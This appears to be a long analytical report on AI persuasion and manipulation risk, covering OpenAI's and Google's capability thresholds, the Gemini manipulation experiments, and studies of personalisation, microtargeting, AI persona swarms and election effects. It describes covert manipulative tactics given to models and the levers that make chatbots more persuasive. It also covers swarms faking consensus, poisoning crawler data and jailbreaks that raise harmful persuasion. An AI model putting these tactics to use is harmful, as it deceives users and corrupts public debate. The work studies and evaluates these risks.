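A company can respond to malicious actors by banning accounts, training its models to refuse, and passing evidence to other companies. These measures hinder operations but rarely end them. One person in Bangladesh who produced fake news with Claude rotated through 29 accounts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes ChatGPT refusing to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, so the refusal affected only part of the effort.

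Bans and refusals do little to reduce harm from ordinary use. Someone who asks whether their partner is manipulative has broken no rule, and refusing to discuss relationships would deprive many people of useful advice. Developers can instead change the product's design and default behaviour, such as whether the model immediately takes the user's side or asks what the partner might say. In 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, redirected sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. If changes like these cut a problem from one weekly user in 10,000 to one in 20,000, they would spare 50,000 people a week in a product with a billion weekly users.

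Such changes have to work across whole conversations. Anthropic says its safeguards operate mainly on individual exchanges and may miss a dependence that develops over weeks. Human reviewers seem unable to catch what the safeguards miss. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with disturbing material among millions of messages.

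Training a model to give the answers that people prefer does not solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers in place of human judges, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how many were disempowering, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Developers also need to check that safeguards work once they are in use. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that one safeguard did not work.

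## How AI companies measure manipulation and set thresholds for it

Some AI companies have tried to treat persuasion the way they treat cyberattacks, by setting a capability threshold and testing whether a model has reached it. OpenAI adopted persuasion levels in 2023 and dropped them in April 2025. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later, and its researchers have since run experiments with more than 10,000 people to work out how to test for it.

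### OpenAI's persuasion levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast. It argued that a model could produce any content within its ability with almost no human work. OpenAI therefore graded models mainly by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

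| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Match a low-quality article | Negligible impact, as such articles are already common |
| Medium | Match typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with an average person | Significant help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and typical scams |
| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
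| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, so the line between medium and high mattered most. That line is also hard to test. An experimenter can give one group an op-ed and another a model's essay, then compare how far each group's views move, but can't run the same comparison with a country-wide change agent, the benchmark for high.

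OpenAI's tests measured abilities close to the medium level. For o1, a model released in 2024, OpenAI took posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and asked human raters to score how persuasive the model's replies and people's replies were. In another test, the model played a con artist trying to get a second model to send it money. OpenAI rated o1 medium because its arguments were about as persuasive as people's but no better than those of the best writers.

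### Why OpenAI dropped the category

Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework. There must be a plausible causal pathway to severe harm, and tests must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or have no feasible way to repair it.

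OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without explaining which ones it failed. Persuasion could meet the severity criterion, since an average loss of $200 for each of a billion users would come to $200 billion. OpenAI's 2023 definition of catastrophe set a similar financial threshold and still covered persuasion. The last criterion is much harder to meet, because people don't immediately feel a harm that builds up over years, and for most of that time somebody could in principle still correct it. Most diffuse harms would fail for the same reason, however large the eventual total.

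OpenAI also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also pointed to its support for provenance standards, which record where a picture or video came from. Such records can help expose a fake video, but they can't show whether a chatbot's argument is misleading. Restrictions on campaigners also do little about persuasion in ordinary chatbot use.

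Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected specifically to the removal of persuasion. One of them was the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he agreed that society has to respond to many aspects of AI persuasion, but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to OpenAI's own description of the critical level, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their interest.

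Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for capabilities that don't yet meet the five criteria but could contribute to severe harm. This objection is the better one because, although OpenAI can reasonably say that a threshold nobody knows how to measure offers little protection, it created the research categories partly for risks whose threat models and tests are immature. Persuasion seems to be a clear example of such a risk.

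Manipulation returned in another document in May 2026, when the company published OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. According to OpenAI (2026), this framework shows how its practices align with California law and the EU's Code of Practice, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework by August, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes this to a model that came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

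### Google's threshold

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Mowshowitz noted that similar frameworks at other AI companies did not include it either. Google added it to its own that September. A model reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts the company has identified, and if this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale. Google classes this as a misuse risk, so its threat model still assumes a malicious actor.

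Google calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The latest version of the framework, from April 2026, adds lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover some other risks, such as biological weapons, but not manipulation.

For each threshold, Google also recommends how well the industry should protect a model from theft. It recommends the same level for manipulation as for cyberattacks. It argues against stronger protection that would greatly hinder innovation, because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

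Under OpenAI's criteria, slow harm is a reason to exclude a risk, whereas Google includes the risk but cites the slowness of the harm to argue against more expensive security. Google's position is easier to defend, but slowness helps only if somebody notices the harm in time. Google does not specify which social defences it means, but they presumably include the press and the courts, which large-scale manipulation could weaken.

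### Process harm and outcome harm

Google's researchers distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to reason and decide freely, and it occurs even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt succeeds and the person acts against their own interests, such as by buying a bad investment.

Propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, serves as a proxy for process harm. Efficacy, which is how much the model changes what people believe or do compared with a control group, serves as a proxy for outcome harm. Google bases its threshold decision mainly on efficacy.

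### What the experiments did

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind.

Participants first rated their view of a topic, such as whether the police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public, from 0 to 100. About a third, chosen at random, then read short arguments on flip cards. The rest discussed the topic with Gemini for at least five exchanges. The researchers gave Gemini the covert goal of winning the participant over to one side. For half of these participants, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and for the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or make up misinformation.

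Participants then rated their view again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate some of a small bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser or stake a bonus of about a dollar on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements and could ask to see a health adviser or spend their bonus on a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and debriefed participants afterwards.

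People who began on the opposite side from the model counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who began neutral or on the model's side counted if they moved at least halfway from their first rating to the model's end of the scale.

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. In the policy studies, 174 of the 553 people who disagreed with the flip cards (31%) switched sides after reading them and 379 did not, so the odds of switching were 0.46. When Gemini had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, 232 of 508 people (46%) switched, and the odds were 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84 divided by 0.46, or 1.83.

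The flip cards were also one-sided, so the odds ratio measures how much more persuasive a conversation is than reading one-sided material. It would probably be higher if the control group had read nothing.

### What the experiments found

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. The table shows how many of the people who started neutral or on the favoured side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

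| Domain | Flip cards | Gemini with a covert goal only | Gemini told to manipulate | Odds ratio when told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 |
| Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Health | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 |

Finance has by far the highest odds ratio, but Gemini moved a smaller share of people there than in either of the other domains. The ratio is high because the baseline cards in finance hardly moved anyone. In health, the cards looked like reviews from other users and were about as effective as Gemini when it was told to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues accept that the baselines may explain part of the difference between domains. A developer could therefore make its model look safer by writing more persuasive cards.

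Actions changed less than beliefs. In the policy studies, 34% of people signed the petition after reading the cards and 40% after talking to a Gemini model told to manipulate them, but donations did not differ significantly. In the finance studies, the share who staked their bonus rose from 52% to 62%. In the health studies, neither action changed significantly.

To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check every Gemini reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, raising doubt about other people and institutions, making users doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal.

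These rates are approximate, because people don't agree on what counts as a cue. The judge was right 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a deliberately difficult set. Human experts who labelled some of the difficult cases agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance. The rates also more than doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%, when a language model simulated the participant. A developer that tested only with simulated users, which is much cheaper than testing with real ones, could badly overestimate how often its model manipulates people.

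A model that uses more manipulative cues isn't necessarily more persuasive. In the policy conversations, Gemini used cues at more than three times the rate when it was instructed to manipulate, but the instruction made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. It did make a significant difference to one outcome in finance and two in health, where the researchers did not count cues. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their minds if Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other people and institutions. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear mostly with people who were already resisting.

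Neither propensity nor efficacy measures successful manipulation, which is what a threshold for harmful manipulation is supposed to be about. Propensity captures manipulation but not its effect. Efficacy includes every change of mind, whether a manipulative tactic or a sound argument caused it, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy." A model that explained the two funds clearly could therefore score as high as one that frightened people into choosing.

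Results also varied by country. India differed significantly from Britain or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the US differed significantly from each other in five of 12. In health and policy, for example, Indian participants were more likely to act but less likely to strengthen their views. These differences suggest that a developer shouldn't assume that results from British or American volunteers hold for its other users. They don't show that Gemini is more or less persuasive in India, because the comparisons combine people who talked to it with people who read the cards.

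### The decision on Gemini 3 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Pro before these studies appeared, and relied on a smaller experiment with 610 people in Britain. Of these, 421 talked to a model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, and the other 189 read flashcards. Google tested both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both beat the flashcards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often, but Google found no significant difference in how much the two models changed people's beliefs and behaviour. Google reported that the results were not close to the alert threshold and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the Critical Capability Level. As with cyberattacks, it didn't publish what result would have counted as reaching the threshold or the level.

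The lack of a significant difference between the models is weak evidence that they are equally persuasive. If half of the 421 people talked to each model, and about half of each group changed their minds, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of around 14 percentage points. A much smaller gap could matter in a product with hundreds of millions of users. Google's comparison with the flashcards doesn't have this weakness, since the effect was large enough to detect. But that comparison shows that the models are persuasive, so it can support the decision only if Google also has a view on how much persuasion is too much.

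### Willingness to persuade

Other tests measure whether a model will agree to argue for something terrible at all. Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and Google reports that few of the replies were overtly harmful.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, built a public test of this kind. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues had one model try to persuade another, playing a user, on topics ranging from ordinary controversies to conspiracy theories and joining a terrorist group. A third model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Many leading models often made such attempts on harmful topics, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) could make them do so more often.

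This kind of test is easy to repeat for every new model, and it exposes no real person to extremist arguments. It is most useful for assessing the risk from malicious actors, who need the model to cooperate. It is less useful for assessing diffuse harms, because a model that refuses to recruit for terrorists could still give millions of people slightly slanted financial advice.

### From one conversation to severe harm

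Google's threshold refers to harm on a severe scale, but its experiments end right after a single conversation. To relate the results to the threshold, an assessor would need to know how long a change in belief lasts, how many people have such conversations, what other influences counteract the change, and how often it leads to real damage. Akbulut and colleagues didn't set out to measure these things. Deliberately causing serious harm would have been unethical, and they acknowledge that studying one person at a time only partly addresses manipulation of whole societies. They treat small effects on individuals as a possible sign of large effects on society.

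An odds ratio is also an awkward unit for this purpose, because its practical meaning depends on how common the outcome already is. An odds ratio of 2 raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but it raises a probability of 1% only to about 2%. Suppose one person in 10,000 would put their savings into a fraudulent scheme, and talking to a model doubles the odds. An experiment with 3,000 people would almost certainly miss this increase, yet among 100 million users it would mean about 10,000 more victims. The experiments could also overstate the danger, because people may be much harder to influence when the money is their own savings than when it is imaginary.

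Google could draw a conclusion about cyberattacks because Gemini 3 Pro failed to complete any of the simulated attacks. In the persuasion tests, the model did have an effect, and no effect size is safe in itself, because a model with half the effect and twice as many users could do just as much harm.

A threshold for manipulation would have to start from a scenario, such as a financial assistant that steers 100 million people towards its owner's riskiest funds. The developer could calculate how large an effect on each person would make the losses severe, then test in an experiment whether its model comes close to that effect. The threshold would still depend heavily on how many people followed the advice and for how long, which the developer can only estimate before release.

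## Personalisation, targeting and volume in AI persuasion

Someone who wants to persuade many people with AI can tailor each message to its reader, send different messages to different groups, or produce far more messages. Each of these needs its own test, although people who warn about AI persuasion often treat them as one danger.

Personalisation adapts a message to one person, for instance by giving the model that person's age and politics before it writes. Researchers can test its effect by comparing the same model with and without that information. Microtargeting chooses which message goes to which group, and a fair test compares it with sending everyone the single best message. Volume is how many messages, personas or conversations an actor can produce and sustain. Its effect depends on how many people pay attention, which an experiment on one conversation can't measure.

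### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The experiments covered 707 positions, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured each effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

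Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model's size, its post-training (the training after it has learned from a huge body of text), its instructions and its access to personal data. The table uses the baselines from the journal version of their paper.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15% |
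| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32% |
| The same, with companies' own finished models | 0.63 | 9.8 | 6% |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 | 27% |
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5% |

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which chatbot replies would be most persuasive. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one this model scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Companies' finished models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were similar to one another.

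Ordinary updates can also make a model more persuasive. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger difference than Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A developer that tested for persuasion only when it released a larger model would have missed this change.

Personal data made little difference however the researchers used it. In one version, the model saw the participant's first rating and their reasons for it. In others, the researchers also used details such as age, education and party to train the chatbot or choose its replies. No method added more than one point. A model without this data could still adapt to whatever the participant typed, so the 0.43 points measure only the benefit of knowing about someone in advance. The 8.5 points already include any benefit from adapting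 during the conversation.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than any other instruction. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

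Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model check 466,769 of these claims. In a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

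The researchers also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, instructions and training used. These conversations moved people's views by 15.9 points. They contained an average of 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one across all conditions.

The false claims are more likely a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy still matters for diffuse harm, because a test that records only changes of opinion will miss the false beliefs people pick up.

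### Why other experiments found more

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans debate topics such as school uniforms online for about ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants ended up closer to their opponent's side were 81% higher than when the opponent was a person without it.

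The 81% is the gain over a human debater, not over a persuader without personal data, as *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports. Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. Personal data therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about half (1.81/1.22 = 1.48). That would still be a large effect, but the estimate comes from only 150 debates of each kind and is barely statistically significant (P = 0.04). Small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect.

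The format may also explain part of the gap. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. They found that personal data hardly changed GPT-4's style, but they suspect the data changed which issues it raised. Picking the right issue presumably matters more in two sentences than in a nine-minute conversation, where a model can try several.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tailored messages to psychological traits instead of demographic facts. ChatGPT and its predecessor GPT-3 wrote the messages, such as one iPhone advert for outgoing people and another for reserved people. Across seven studies with 1,788 participants, people generally preferred messages that matched their traits, although matching on some traits, such as agreeableness, made no difference.

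Most of these studies compared a matching message with one written for a different kind of person. This can exaggerate the benefit of personalisation, because a message that fits badly may be worse than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals, and those tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one of two studies. Matz and colleagues did compare personalised adverts with generic ones in their last study, and count the result as further evidence for personalisation.

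These studies also relied mainly on participants' ratings of how persuasive a message was. In the most rigorous version, each of 320 people saw only one advert and one political speech. People rated messages matched to them as more persuasive, but were not significantly more willing to spend or donate money. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats rated persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes because a person can admire an advert without wanting the product.

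Attitudes may also be a poor guide to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI to persuade people to act, for example by signing real petitions or giving to charity. Across 14,779 participants, they found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on actions. Supplying information changed attitudes but did not explain the changes in action. The 0.43-point figure is therefore good evidence that personal data add little to a long argument about policy, but weak evidence about whether they help persuade someone to donate.

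None of these experiments tested a chatbot that remembers a user for months, the kind of personalisation ordinary users are most likely to encounter. The wider literature offers little evidence either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed only one study that explicitly personalised its messages.

### Microtargeting

Microtargeting works only if groups respond differently to the same messages. Suppose one message moves older voters by 4 points and younger voters by 2, and another does the reverse. If the groups are the same size, sending everyone the same message moves people by 3 points on average, while sending each group its better message moves them by 4. But if one message moves both groups by 3 points and the other moves both by 4, targeting gains nothing over sending everyone the stronger message.

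*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) compared targeted political messages with untargeted ones. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the study assigned more than 5,000 people to a control group, targeted messages, randomly chosen messages, or the message that had done best in earlier surveys. Targeting had an advantage on immigration, but the benefit varied a lot between the two policies studied. MIT News reported that targeting on several attributes worked no better than targeting on one. A campaign that knows only which party someone supports might therefore gain as much as one with a detailed profile.

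Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that personalised messages were no more persuasive than generic ones. Although the title refers to microtargeting, the experiment tested personalisation, because GPT-4 wrote a new 200-word message for each person using between one and nine attributes, such as age, religion or party. Among 8,587 Americans, generic messages moved opinion by 6.2 points, messages tailored to the reader by 4.8, and messages tailored to somebody else by 3.1. The gap between generic messages and those tailored to the reader could be due to chance, and messages based on nine attributes were no more persuasive than those based on one.

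Tappin and colleagues could use earlier surveys to see which messages worked, while GPT-4 had to predict this from a list of attributes and may have done so badly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that models can reduce groups to stereotypes, which readers may find off-putting. They stress in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their result does not rule out AI improving personalised persuasion.

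Later studies disagree about whether personalisation makes messages more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that AI messages shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear advantage for customised messages over a single generic one. By contrast, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that people rated real political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit of adverts tailored to personality. Ratings of adverts tend to give more favourable results than measured changes in attitude.

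### Volume and false consensus

AI could matter more by making it easy to imitate a crowd. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to how people respond. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

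Such a swarm could create a false consensus. Its personas join different communities and introduce the same idea in each community's language. They like and repeat one another's posts, so the idea seems popular with people who have nothing else in common. Real members see many apparently independent people expressing the idea, take this as evidence of what others think, and may change their own views or pass the idea on.

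Suppose 60 of a forum's 200 active members (30%) hold a certain view. Adding 80 fake personas who share it would raise apparent support to 140 out of 280, or half. In a community of a million, the same increase would take 400,000 personas. Small communities, such as a local group or the members of one profession, are therefore much easier targets than a whole country.

Schroeder and colleagues present these pathways as conditional, and the evidence that they work is thin. The nearest precedent is the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which used human staff. 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the limits that cost and speed placed on human operators. But if the posts failed because few people were interested in them, posting a thousand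 times as many might reach the same few people.

### Is attention the limit?

Simon and Altay argue that people already have far more to read and watch than they have time for, so extra content changes little. They cite a field study in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters were shown an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. This is strong evidence that simply showing people more adverts has little effect. It is weaker evidence that swarms would have little effect, because voters can recognise an advert, whereas a swarm's personas pass for neighbours or colleagues.

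Conversations also take up the audience's time. A million nine-minute conversations would take human persuaders 150,000 hours. AI removes nearly all of that labour, but the audience would still spend 150,000 hours talking. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results, since it is unclear how many people would sustain a demanding political discussion outside a paid survey. Even so, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with members of the public.

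Some uses of volume don't need a large audience. A swarm of accounts that harasses a journalist needs to reach only one person, who may find the abuse hard to ignore. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them and future models will learn from them. If this works, the false claims would reach people through chatbots they already use and trust. Limits on public attention offer little protection against these uses, so an assessor has to examine them separately.

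### What a model test can capture

Personalisation is the easiest of the three to test before release. A developer can randomly vary whether its model receives personal data and measure the difference in persuasion. The test needs to use the kinds of data the product will have, because the effect of knowing someone's age and political party is weak evidence of the effect of having a year of their private conversations.

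A test can show whether groups respond differently to a model's messages, but the practical advantage of microtargeting depends on how much a campaign knows about its audience and whether it can reach each group separately. That advantage could also grow after the model is released. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to run millions of small comparisons and spread whichever version of a message works best, which would give AI the evidence about real responses that GPT-4 lacked.

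The volume of AI persuasion depends mostly on how a model is deployed. In a closed test environment, a developer can check how many consistent personas its model can run at once, and whether they evade the software that platforms use to detect coordinated accounts. It can't learn from these tests how long such accounts would survive on a real platform or how many people would listen to them. Estimating how their influence would then spread from person to person requires a model of a whole population.

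The effect of personalisation is the easiest quantity to test, but it may matter least. An operator could match the 5% gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found from personal data by having similar conversations with 5% more people. Developers and platforms should therefore track how many different people talk to persuasive AI accounts after release, and for how long, even if pre-release tests found little benefit from personalisation.

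## From small effects on individuals to effects on elections

To estimate how far an AI model could sway an election, an assessor has to combine the effect of a single conversation, as measured in experiments, with evidence on how many voters the model would reach, how long the effect would last and how the other side would respond. Much of that evidence points to smaller effects than the experiments alone suggest.

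### The calculation

An assessor can estimate the change in a candidate's vote share by multiplying six numbers:

change in vote share = reach × engagement × effect × conversion × persistence × (1 − counter-persuasion)

Reach is the share of voters a campaign contacts, and engagement is the share of those contacted who have a conversation. The effect is the average change that one conversation causes. Conversion is the number of votes that each point of attitude change produces, or 1 if the experiment measured vote choice directly. Persistence is the share of the effect that remains on election day, and counter-persuasion is the share of this remainder that the other side cancels.

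Suppose a campaign texts half of a state's 5 million voters, and one in ten of those texted chats with its AI model. That is 250,000 people, or 5% of the electorate. If the conversations raise support for the candidate by 4 percentage points, 10,000 more people support the candidate. If 40% of the effect lasts until election day and the other side does not respond, the candidate gains 4,000 votes, or 0.08 points of vote share. The margin moves by 4,000 votes if these people would otherwise have stayed at home, and by 8,000 if they would all have voted for the rival, who then loses 4,000 votes too.

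A change of 8,000 votes in 5 million would decide only a very close race, but such races happen. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

### AI conversations about candidates

The best-known evidence on candidates comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025). The researchers randomly assigned people to chat with an AI model that promoted one of the leading candidates in a national election, and measured their opinions and voting intentions before and after (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The table shows how far the chatbots moved people who favoured the other side. It also shows the share of respondents who reported a change in voting intention, as reported in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies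 Find*.

| Election | Participants | Shift on a 100-point scale | Reported a changed voting intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | More than 2,300 | 3.9 towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump | 1 in 25 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 | 1 in 10 |

The shift towards Harris was roughly four times the effect of traditional adverts that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. The conversations lasted only about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, and a chatbot that backed a participant's own candidate had little effect. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in a separate test with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. People who knew less about politics also moved more.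 Chatbots seem to have most influence where opinions are least settled, and opinions in a US presidential election are among the most settled.

The chatbots were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones.

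A 4-point shift on a 100-point scale can change more or less than 4% of votes, depending on how many people are close to switching sides. A Trump supporter who rated Harris at 10 and now rates her at 14 will still vote for Trump. Suppose 1,000 opponents of a candidate rate her between 0 and 50, and anyone who passes 50 switches sides. If the ratings are evenly spread, there are 20 people at each point, and a 4-point shift makes 80 of them switch. If most people are near zero and only five are at each point close to 50, the same shift makes 20 switch.

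The US figure of one in 25, which is the source of the example's 4-point effect, avoids this problem because it refers to voting intentions. It could still be too high, because some of those people might have changed their minds anyway and some might have moved away from the chatbot's candidate.

People also don't always act on their intentions. In the petition and donation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on actions, so estimating its effect on votes from its effect on attitudes could give a figure that is too high or too low. All eight strategies designed to change behaviour changed it more than the strategy that was best at changing attitudes, which suggests that a chatbot designed to win votes might win more of them than one designed to change attitudes.

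### How long the effect lasts

News Central TV reports that about a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month, as did about half in the large British experiments on policy issues. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found similar persistence in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In the first of their two experiments, 5,198 Americans chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase (38%) remained five weeks later.

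That percentage depends on the question. When the researchers averaged answers to three questions about benefits for immigrants, on a five-point scale, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained. So 40% is a reasonable but imprecise guess for the share of the effect that remains after one month.

It is a worse guess for an election campaign. If a third of an effect remains after one month and the decline continues at the same rate, only a ninth remains after two. Holding the conversations closer to election day would leave less time for the effect to fade, but experiments on real campaigns suggest that late persuasion may have no effect even initially.

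### What real campaigns achieve

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017), the review that Simon and Altay cite, put the average effect of campaigning at zero. It combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones by Kalla and Broockman. In a field experiment, a real campaign contacts a random selection of voters before a real election, and researchers compare them with voters it didn't contact. The zero applies to contact in the last two months before a general election. Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the earlier studies was that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate they would accept was one in 175. If AI did no better, the 250,000 conversations in the example would yield about 310 votes, or at most about 1,430, instead of 4,000.

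Contact earlier in the year often seemed to work when researchers measured its effect immediately. But in the few experiments where they measured again later, the effect had disappeared.

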